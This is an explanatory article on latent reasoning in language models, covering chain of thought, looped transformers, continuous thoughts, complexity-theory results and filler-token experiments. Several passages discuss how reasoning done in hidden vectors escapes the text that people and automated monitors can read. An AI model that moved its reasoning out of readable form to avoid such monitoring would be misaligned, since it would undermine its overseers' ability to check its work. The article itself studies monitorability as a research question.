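# Latent reasoning in language models: thinking in hidden states instead of written steps

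## What is latent reasoning, and how does it differ from writing out the steps?

In latent reasoning, a language model works through a problem in the vectors of numbers inside its network, or in symbols that mean nothing in any human language, without writing its intermediate steps in ordinary language. It does this extra computation while answering. Most of today's reasoning models instead write out their steps in words and numbers as a chain of thought (CoT), which they read back as they go before giving an answer.

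Latent reasoning can be faster than writing out the steps, and its intermediate steps may be richer. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that many words in a written chain, such as "so" and "the", add nothing to the reasoning. Each of them still takes a full run of computation. The drawback of latent reasoning is that people mostly cannot read the vectors that replace the words. This drawback became news in September 2026, when several AI safety experts were alarmed by reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly (Fortune, 2026).

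### How a model produces one token

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each vector, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. "Hidden" means only that the vector stays inside the network, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains.

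At the top of the stack, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Each run from the bottom of the stack to the top is called a forward pass and normally produces one token. The new token goes at the end of the text, its embedding enters at the bottom of the stack, and the next forward pass begins. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latent space" for the continuous space that contains all these hidden states, hence the name "latent reasoning".

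Models keep a cache so they don't have to recompute everything about the earlier text on every pass. For each position, attention in each layer computes a key, which helps determine how relevant the position is to later ones, and a value, which is the content later positions take from it if it is relevant. The key-value cache stores both. Apart from the chosen token, this cache is the only way one pass affects the next.

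### Why writing the steps down helps

A model with 32 layers applies them one after another in every forward pass, whether it is asked for the capital of France or the answer to a long multiplication. A longer prompt gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a long enough calculation will need more layers than a single pass has.

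The cache does not get round this. Layer 10 at a new position can use the keys and values that layer 10 computed at earlier positions, so a result that first appeared at layer 30 is available to later passes only from layer 31 upwards. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, draw the consequence: in a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the chain of thought is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. (Their "opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable text.)

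Writing out a step therefore feeds its result back into the model as well as explaining the reasoning. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of a model asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the sum is right but the product is 25, then goes back and tries 3 and 7. Once the model has written "25", that result enters the first layer as ordinary input, and the model can use all 32 layers to work out what to do next. Writing 50 tokens allows a chain of up to 50 × 32 = 1,600 layer applications, compared with 32 in a single pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. The comparison is fair, except that the model has no other way to carry a finished result back to the first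 layer.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put the contrast into two lines. In written reasoning, each step is

$$y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t))$$

where $x_t$ is the current internal vector, $S_t$ is the stored context (in a standard transformer, the cache) and $y_{t+1}$ is the next token. In latent reasoning it is

$$z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$$

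with a vector $z$ in place of the token. The decoding step has gone. These equations fit some methods better than others, but they locate the disagreement: is there anything in the vector, beyond the chosen token, that was worth keeping?

### How much fits through a token

Some information is certainly lost at that point. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* identifies two losses. The model compresses its internal vector into a distribution over tokens, and sampling then discards all of that distribution except one token. Suppose that after rejecting 5 and 5 the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4. If sampling picks "4", the next pass receives the ordinary embedding for "4", which is the same whatever probability "3" had. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes such alternatives as discarded at decoding, which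 slightly overstates the loss because the cache still holds keys and values computed on the way to them. But the lower layers can't reach those and have only the token to start from.

The usual way to express the loss is in bits. A token from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ can carry at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits. For the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 models that comes to just under 17. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, divide one by the other to bound the number of tokens $L$ that a single vector could encode:

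$$L \le \frac{d_{model} \times b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

Here $d_{model}$ is the number of entries in the vector and $b$ is the number of bits per entry. For the figures above, $L$ is about 3,860. Other versions of this calculation use the same formula with different inputs. For example, Zhu and colleagues use a vector of 2,560 numbers and a 15-bit token, and get a ratio of about 2,700.

The figure of 65,536 bits is an upper limit, far above what has been reached in practice. It counts every distinct setting of the 4,096 numbers as a separate message, even settings that differ only in the last binary digit of one entry, and it assumes that the rest of the network could distinguish them all. Kuratov and colleagues tested how close one can get to this limit. They froze a model, placed a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector, separately for each text, until the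 model reproduced the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. However, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by only about 4,900 bits, or 7 per cent of the limit. The passages could be so long because ordinary prose is partly predictable. Without the vector, the model already predicted roughly 30 per cent of the tokens correctly and could narrow down many of the others, so the vector had to supply only about three bits per token, well below the 17 needed to pick a token from the whole vocabulary. With random words instead of prose, the maximum length fell to 792 tokens, but the number of bits hardly changed.

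The 4,900 bits came from an outside search through possible vectors, but a model that reasons latently has to produce its vectors itself, in one pass. Kuratov and colleagues note that when a trained network does the compressing, lossless compression typically stops at around ten tokens per vector.

Being able to reproduce a text is also different from being able to use it. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a stricter standard. The earlier test gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each point and counted a passage as stored at 99 per cent accuracy. When the model had to generate the text by itself, it often went wrong at the first or second token and never recovered. Tarasov and colleagues therefore added the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction throughout. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced about 1,440 tokens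 on average. They then put the finished vector in front of the text it encoded and gave the models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell, although the full text was still there to read, and the models almost completely lost the ability to answer when they had to write out their answers. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored that ability. These results suggest that the vector forces a particular output, which Tarasov and colleagues call "brittle steering", and that the model cannot use the vector's contents for anything else.

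A token is still a narrow channel, but a ratio in the thousands between a hidden state's raw capacity and a token's doesn't predict how much latent reasoning will help. Measuring the useful capacity of a hidden state requires experiments on models that reason with one.

### Where the extra computation goes

The methods differ in where they add computation. The sum-and-product problem can illustrate all of them, but the contents it assigns to the vectors are hypothetical. Whether real hidden states hold anything so orderly is much disputed.

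Pause and filler tokens have no content, but each adds a position where the model computes another column of hidden states before it answers. If ten dots follow the question, for example, the model's layers can use those positions to test 4 and 6 alongside 3 and 7. The dots are the same whatever the layers find, so they can't carry results back to the first layer. The method therefore adds parallel computation but doesn't let the model perform more steps in sequence.

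Other methods feed vectors back into the model as input. A continuous thought is a final hidden state used directly as the next input, without choosing a token. The best-known example is Coconut, which researchers at Meta built in 2024. A soft token is an average of several token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, so it stays closer to the vocabulary. After rejecting 5 and 5, the model passes on a vector that represents both 4 and 3 and postpones the choice between them. As a soft token, this vector would be 0.6 times the embedding for "4" plus 0.4 times the embedding for "3".

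Abstract tokens are new discrete symbols that a model learns to reason with. They go through the same loop as words, so each token is still limited to about 17 bits. They shorten the sequence because each one stands for more reasoning. For example, a single symbol can replace "5 times 5 is 25, which is too big, so move the numbers apart".

A looped transformer adds depth by running some of its layers several times before it emits a token. Over four passes through the same layers, the hidden state above the question changes from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then to 3 and 7, before the model writes a digit.

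The remaining family revises a whole draft. A diffusion model starts from an answer made of blanks or noise and refines its parts in any order over many rounds. An energy-based model learns to score how badly an answer fits the question, and changes the answer to lower the score. Either could begin with "5 and 5" and adjust both numbers together until the product is right, whereas an ordinary model cannot change the first 5 once it has written it, and can only add a correction later. This family is a borderline case of latent reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that a text diffusion model's intermediate drafts are themselves made of tokens and could reasonably count as readable.

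Surveys of the field sort the same work into two broader categories, "horizontal" and "vertical" methods, but define "horizontal" somewhat differently. Chen and colleagues use it for methods that insert latent steps along the sequence before the answer. Zhu and colleagues use it for models that carry a running memory from position to position, whether or not they take extra steps. Both use "vertical" for repeated passes through layers.

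### Reasoning that exists but that users do not see

Latent reasoning is different from hiding written reasoning from users, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI has withheld most of its models' reasoning traces from users since o1, its first reasoning model, as Raschka points out, and a product may show a short summary instead. Both look much the same to the user, who sees a pause and then an answer. But a hidden trace is still ordinary text on the company's servers, where staff can read it and automated monitors can scan it, whereas reasoning done in vectors produces no such text.

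A single model can reason in hidden states and also write out its steps. A looped transformer still produces tokens one at a time and can still write a long chain of thought, but it does more computation between one token and the next. The September 2026 coverage of Astra tended to conflate the two kinds of reasoning. According to Hashim, *The Information* cited an anonymous source who said that Astra uses looped layers. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka thinks it is probably true, but doubts that looping does much to obscure the chain of thought.

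Even in a conventional model, every forward pass is unreadable computation, and the written steps may leave out or misdescribe what happened between tokens. The difference between written and latent reasoning is therefore partly one of degree, and depends on how much a model can compute before it has to write something down.

### The word "neuralese"

Reasoning in unreadable vectors is informally called "neuralese", a name that comes from research on communication between separate agents. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) suggested it in *Translating Neuralese* for the language that pairs of artificial agents developed when they learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. The cars might report their coordinates at every moment, or only announce when they enter and leave the crossing. Both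 strategies work, and an onlooker who sees only lists of numbers cannot easily tell which one the cars are using.

Andreas and colleagues wanted to translate the vectors into English. They built a dictionary by treating a vector and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Their slides for the paper show a block of six numbers translated as "all clear".

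The word "neuralese" later came to describe the inner workings of a single agent rather than messages between agents. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, uses it for a model that passes its own high-dimensional vectors back to its early layers, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information" than tokens would. It uses this name because people would probably find such vectors hard to interpret. *What is neuralese?* also uses this narrower sense, in which a stream of numbers replaces the English chain of thought. Hashim uses the word more loosely, for any reasoning that a model does "in its head" in a form people cannot reliably follow.

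The Astra dispute depended partly on which sense of "neuralese" people meant. A looped model that still writes out its steps is not neuralese in the narrow sense, but it is a move toward neuralese in the loose sense. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addressed the loose sense when he wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

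## What can hidden computation do in theory that written steps cannot?

The main theoretical advantage of hidden computation is that it can finish in fewer steps. When parts of a problem can be solved in parallel, one step of vector computation can replace many written steps. Hidden computation makes few new problems solvable, because a transformer with enough written steps could in principle already solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable time. Written steps have the advantage on some problems where randomness helps.

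These expressivity results concern whether some setting of a model's weights would solve a problem for inputs of every length, and how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. They ignore constant factors and do not show whether training would find those weights.

### What a single pass can compute

Theorists compare a model that answers at once, with its fixed number of layers, to a circuit of simple logic gates. Each gate reads any number of bits and outputs, for example, whether all, any or most of them are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. These are problems that many people working in parallel could solve in a few rounds, such as multiplying two long numbers or finding the median of a list.

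According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC0. Some simple-sounding problems probably lie outside it. One is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of instructions rearranges them. Another is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a set of points joined by one-way links (graph reachability, or connectivity). This is not certain because the proofs assume that TC0 is smaller than certain other classes, which complexity theorists widely believe.

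### What written steps add

The gain depends on how many steps the model may write, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked it out for several step counts in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length n (about 20 steps for a million tokens), the gain is slight at best. With n steps, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. The sets of strings that such machines recognise are called regular languages. A finite-state machine can solve the cup problem, and a transformer can do the same by writing down the current order after every instruction.

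A transformer can decide graph reachability with about n² written steps. If the number of steps may be any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote on each square of its tape. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

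For several problems, even the best chain of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the input's length, at least in a simplified model where each attention head reads only one position. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. Deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s (its parity) takes a number of steps proportional to the string's length. Finding a median and computing the middle digit of a long product take at least proportionally as many steps as the input grows.

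### Filler tokens add width and loops add depth

An input of n tokens gives a transformer only n positions to compute in, and some TC0 circuits have too many gates to fit. Filler tokens add positions. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that this lets transformers solve some problems they otherwise could not. In their construction, each filler token represents one gate or one wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers compute one layer of gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that with enough filler, a fixed-depth transformer can solve every problem in TC0 but none outside it, because filler adds no depth.

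Even within TC0, the benefit depends on how one models attention. Amiri and colleagues showed that if each head reads a single position, no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough to compute parity. This limit doesn't apply to heads that average over many positions, because they can count the 1s. London and Kanade trained a small model to compute parity with pause tokens.

Running layers repeatedly adds depth. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that about log₂ n loops are enough to recognise regular languages and solve graph connectivity. For connectivity, the model starts by recording which pairs of points have a direct link. In each loop, it checks every pair for a halfway point that joins two routes it has already recorded. It finds every route of up to two links after one loop, four after two, and eight after three, so a graph of 1,000 points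 takes ten loops. For the cups, the model can similarly merge neighbouring instructions into one combined rearrangement, then keep merging the results in pairs. By contrast, a transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of steps stays inside TC0.

The graph construction reduces depth by increasing width. For a graph of n points, it needs n³ filler tokens, one for each combination of start, halfway point and end. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 ordinary layers are deep enough for graphs of 128 points and that 80 are deep enough for 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. But 128 points require about two million filler tokens, and 2.1 billion would require around 10²⁸. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contains another logarithmic construction for reachability, with the warning that few loops do not imply little total work.

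*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two more generally by treating a calculation as a diagram in which each operation is linked to the earlier results it depends on. An arithmetic expression that combines 64 numbers in evenly nested pairs has 63 operations but only six levels of nesting. The paper's written-step construction handles one operation per step, so it needs about 63 steps. A looped model, or one that feeds back continuous thoughts, can handle a whole level at once, so it needs about six iterations, but it must be large enough to hold all the operations.

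Their formal result uses the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC⁰ except that the circuit's depth may grow as fast as (log n)ᵏ. With (log n)ᵏ latent iterations, a model can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written steps, it stays within TCᵏ⁻¹, because a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce any run of log n written steps, which reduces the total depth needed by a factor of log n. If the two classes differ, as theorists expect, a model can solve more problems with latent iterations than with the same number of written steps.

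Xu and Sato also trained small models on problems of this kind. On connectivity in 32-node graphs, a looped model reached 99.0 per cent accuracy with six loops, while written chains reached 88.2 per cent with 32 steps and 100 per cent with 64. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4 per cent with four loops, while written chains reached 82.5 per cent with 64 steps. The looped model did worse on edit distance (the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another), reaching 90.7 per cent with eight loops against 94.8 per cent for 64 written steps. Each loop takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes every position in the sequence, but Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time on parallel hardware, which is partly idle when a model writes one token at a time.

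### One vector that holds a whole search

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction for solving graph reachability with continuous thoughts. The model receives a list of one-way links, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable from the starting node. For example, suppose there are six nodes with the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 6→4, the starting node is 1, and the candidates are 5 and 6.

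Each node $v$ has an embedding $u_v$ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start, the construction makes the $c$-th continuous thought

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

which is the sum of the embeddings of all those nodes, rescaled to length 1. Zhu, Hao and colleagues call this a superposition. In the example it develops as follows.

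| Step | Nodes reached so far | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $u_1$ |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | $(u_1+u_2+u_3)/\sqrt{3}$ |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4+u_5)/\sqrt{5}$ |

Two layers are enough to get from one row to the next. The first layer gathers the source and target of each link into one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose source it contains and adds that link's target to itself. At step 1 the thought contains nodes 2 and 3, so it adds 4 and 5 together. The link 6→4 gets almost no attention because $u_6$ is at right angles to everything in the sum. Attention never falls exactly to zero, so small amounts of the wrong nodes are added too. The second layer's final operation removes any component below a threshold and makes the rest equal. To answer, the model compares the last thought with the two candidates. Node 5 scores $1/\sqrt{5}$,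 or about 0.45, and node 6 scores 0.

A model that samples a written path has to choose between 2 and 3 at the first step. If it writes 3, it can write 5 next and finish. If it writes 2, it goes on to 4, reaches a dead end and has to return to the start. It could avoid guessing by writing out the whole search, but then it must list the possibilities one at a time. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives a procedure for this that takes about n² steps, because the model writes an updated entry for each of the n nodes for every node it visits.

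*Reasoning by Superposition* gives a bound of D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter (the most links on a shortest route between any two nodes). It compares this with n² written steps, where n is the number of nodes, for what it describes as the best known method, but leaves open whether written chains need that many. The gap may well be smaller, because in Amiri and colleagues' one-position model of attention, the number of written steps required is proportional to the number of links times log n. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 links, that is on the order of 20,000 steps, compared with a million for n². The diameter can also be large. If the 1,000 nodes form a single line, D is 999, so continuous thoughts need about as many steps as there are nodes, whereas the doubling method needs ten loops.

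### What choosing a token is good for

Sampling can help with some tasks, although the earlier comparisons treated it as a loss of information. Suppose a logical formula is true when any one of many conditions holds, and the task is to estimate how many settings of its variables make it true. Counting them exactly is generally intractable, but a model that samples its written steps can make a good estimate by drawing settings at random in a suitable way and checking them. Xu and Sato define latent steps as deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same vectors. They proved that sampled written reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning cannot approximate in any polynomial number of iterations. The proof assumes that randomness helps with such counting problems, which theorists have not proved in general.

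A similar result holds for drawing random solutions. When Xu and Sato asked trained models for random valid colourings of a graph, the written-step model covered the possibilities fairly evenly, while the looped model repeatedly produced colourings from a smaller set. The advantage of written steps comes from randomness rather than language, so the theorem would not cover a latent method that added noise to its vectors.

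Choosing a token also wipes out small errors. If slight noise in a hidden state doesn't change which token comes out on top, the next pass starts from exactly the same embedding as it would have without the noise. A continuous thought passes the noise on. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that after $M$ steps the expected squared error is the error introduced by one step multiplied by

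$$\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}$$

where $L$ measures how far a step can stretch the difference between two states. With $L = 1.1$ and 20 steps, the multiplier is about 211. With $L = 0.9$ it is about 5 and hardly grows after that, so the problem is serious only if the model's steps amplify differences. The matching guarantee for written steps is also weaker than it looks, since it covers only noise too small to change the token. A chain that writes down a wrong digit carries that error forward too.

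### From existence proofs to trained models

Several of these constructions need resources that real models lack. The superposition proof gives every token in the vocabulary its own perpendicular direction, which takes one entry per token, and each vector holds three blocks of that size. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, that means more than 380,000 entries, compared with 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhu, Hao and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular directions would take far fewer entries, but their theorem assumes exact right angles. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, with wider vectors for longer inputs. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), some other proofs about looping let the weights depend on the number of loops, but an actual looped model has to use the same weights however many times it loops.

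These results also depend on numerical precision. Many of the proofs let the number of bits per entry grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is roughly enough to give every position its own number. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that if the precision stays constant, transformers with filler tokens drop from the TC classes to the AC classes, whose circuits have no majority gates. At fixed depth, such circuits cannot compute parity.

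Training is another obstacle. Parity lies inside TC0, yet transformers consistently struggle to learn it on long inputs without written steps. Amiri and colleagues say this is because flipping any single bit flips the answer. Computing such a function requires very finely tuned weights, which ordinary training tends not to find.

The evidence on depth is more encouraging. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary, unlooped transformers on a version of the cup problem. The models needed about 4.8 more layers each time the list of instructions doubled in length, close to what the proofs suggested. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle only about seven more instructions. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses the training of a simplified two-layer model and finds that, under mild assumptions, its attention does not become so concentrated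 on one candidate that the others are lost. Whether larger trained models search this way has to be tested by experiment.

A model can also learn a slower method than the best one available. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a model that reused its layers learned graph reachability from examples one to five links long. It needed one pass per link, so it had not learned the doubling method. With enough passes, its accuracy was perfect on routes of up to eight links but fell to chance at ten. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the general point that expressivity proofs establish what a looped block can represent but don't predict how a trained block behaves when run for more loops than in training.

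## Can tokens with no content help a model think?

Some language models answer more accurately when a row of dots, or a count from 1 to 300, comes between the question and the answer. The extra tokens are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the particular question, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. In early experiments, this helped only if researchers had trained the model to use such tokens. Several large models released since 2024 benefit without that training, though others don't.

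### More positions, same number of layers

Filler tokens add parallel computation but no further steps in sequence. With ten dots after a question of 40 tokens, each layer computes 50 vectors instead of 40, and the answer position can draw on all of them. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Think before you speak* as extra width at the same depth. Dots take less time than written steps, however, because the model can process them all at once along with the question, whereas it has to write a chain one token at a time.

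### Training a model to pause

Goyal and colleagues trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters with a pause token, a new vocabulary entry with its own learned embedding. During pretraining on 200 billion tokens of web text, they inserted pauses at random positions, up to a tenth as many as the tokens in each sequence, and did not train the models to predict them. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses after each question, and ignored the output until the last pause.

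The larger model beat an ordinarily trained one on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and 8 points higher on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths word problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. The extra positions may have helped on SQuAD by letting the lower layers pick out more details of the passage for the higher layers to combine.

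The model needed the pauses from the start of its training. Adding them only in fine-tuning improved about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and lowered the GSM8k score. Giving an ordinary model 10 or 50 full stops only at inference improved nothing. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation. More pauses weren't always better, since on GSM8k ten helped but fifty erased the gain. The smaller model improved on six tasks, compared with eight for the larger one, although one might expect a model with less capacity to need the extra computation most.

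### A problem that splits into independent checks

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a cleaner demonstration in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, using a puzzle called 3SUM. They chose it because it should be too hard for a small transformer to solve all at once but divides easily into parallel pieces. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the task is to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit place. Only the last digit of each sum counts, so 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 is treated as 0.

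Suppose the list is A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The list has six pairs, and each pair determines the third string that would complete it.

| Pair | Sum | Third string needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D sum to zero. A model could use six dots, one for each row, to add the pair in one layer and check for the missing string in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any dot found a match. Because no row depends on the result of another, the model needs the same few layers for any number of pairs, provided there are enough dots.

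Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots. Without them it reached 66 per cent, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. On lists of six strings, the model could learn the task with or without dots. To check whether the model used the dots for useful computation, they froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent when the layer had 60 per cent of the dots.

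Learning to use the dots was hard. In the successful runs, half of the training examples showed a written chain that listed the pair sums, much as the table does. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 per cent on lists of 14 strings. Pfau and colleagues also tried a written chain closer to how a person might work, which checks the first digits of each triple and goes on to the second digits only if the first ones cancel. Each step of that chain depends on an earlier result, and in eight of nine runs the models trained on it learned nothing they could use with dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that large models would come to use filler if ordinary text contained enough examples of reasoning that can be split into parallel steps, but they doubted that adding integers would be a rich enough task to show this.

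### Large models that gain without training

In the first tests on large models, Sachan (2023) found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 (*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*). A fixed string carries no information about the task, so a commenter on that post argued that filler could only be neutral or harmful. But a model that already has all the information it needs may still need more computation to use it.

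*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports a different result with newer models. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to give a number immediately, with no written steps. The filler came after the problem and counted from 1 to either 100 or 300. The problems were 907 mostly easy competition questions and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death.

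Two papers from July 2026 covered a wider range of models and tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 because their public weights made it possible to examine the models' internals. Their tasks included systems of equations in which each unknown depends on the one before, and questions that ask for the last letter of an Indian state's capital.

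| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | 45% | 51% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 47% | 59% | Greenblatt |
| GPT-5.1 | Competition maths | 21% | 20% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two chained facts | 46% | 60% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three chained facts | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 72% | 82% | Baherwani and colleagues |
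| Llama 4 Maverick | Multiplication | 77% | 83% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18% | 36% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Letter of a looked-up name | 61% | 70% | Brauer and colleagues |

The effect varies by task. DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its score on systems of equations, but Greenblatt found no significant gain on arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro improved on competition maths and questions that require chaining facts, but counting to 100 cut its arithmetic score from 53 to 32 per cent.

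A few of the figures are also less reliable than they appear. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues measured, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably mostly an artefact. The model often wrote out steps despite its instructions, and the researchers discarded those responses, which would tend to leave the easier problems.

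The choice of filler affects some models far more than others. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 scored 50 or 51 per cent on competition maths whether the filler was counting, dots or lorem ipsum (a printer's dummy text). Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 91 per cent to almost zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and began to write at length.

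### Repeating the problem

Repeating the question also adds positions, but these positions have content. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a model processes the start of a prompt without any information from the end. In a second copy of the question, every token can attend to the whole first copy.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven models in early 2025. It significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened none. In the most striking case, the prompt listed 50 names and then requested the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 per cent, presumably because the second copy of the list came after the model had already processed the request. Repetition made little difference when the models wrote out their reasoning.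 Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question.

They also padded the prompt with dots to the same length, which did not help, though their prompt told the models to ignore the dots. For these older models, the benefit came from rereading. Greenblatt's results for stronger models were different. Opus 4.5 reached 60 per cent on arithmetic with ten copies of the problem and 59 per cent with counting, and the two methods tied on competition maths. Weaker models tended to gain more from repeats. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 25 to 33 per cent on arithmetic with repeats but only to 26 per cent with counting. Most models seem able to use a second reading, but only more capable ones seem able to use empty positions.

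### Where the gains come from

Filler might help only by changing how the model interprets the prompt, perhaps by signalling that the problem needs care. After a reader raised this possibility, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler was coming and then left it out. Accuracy was 46 per cent, about the same as with no filler at all. With real filler it was 51 per cent, even when the prompt called the tokens distractors.

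The gain from filler depends on where it is placed, which is further evidence against a general effect of odd-looking prompts. If dots give the model room to work on the question, they should not help when they come before it, because they cannot attend to later tokens. On multiplication with Opus 4.5, Baherwani and colleagues measured a gain of 8.9 points with filler after the question and 1.6 points with filler before it. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question.

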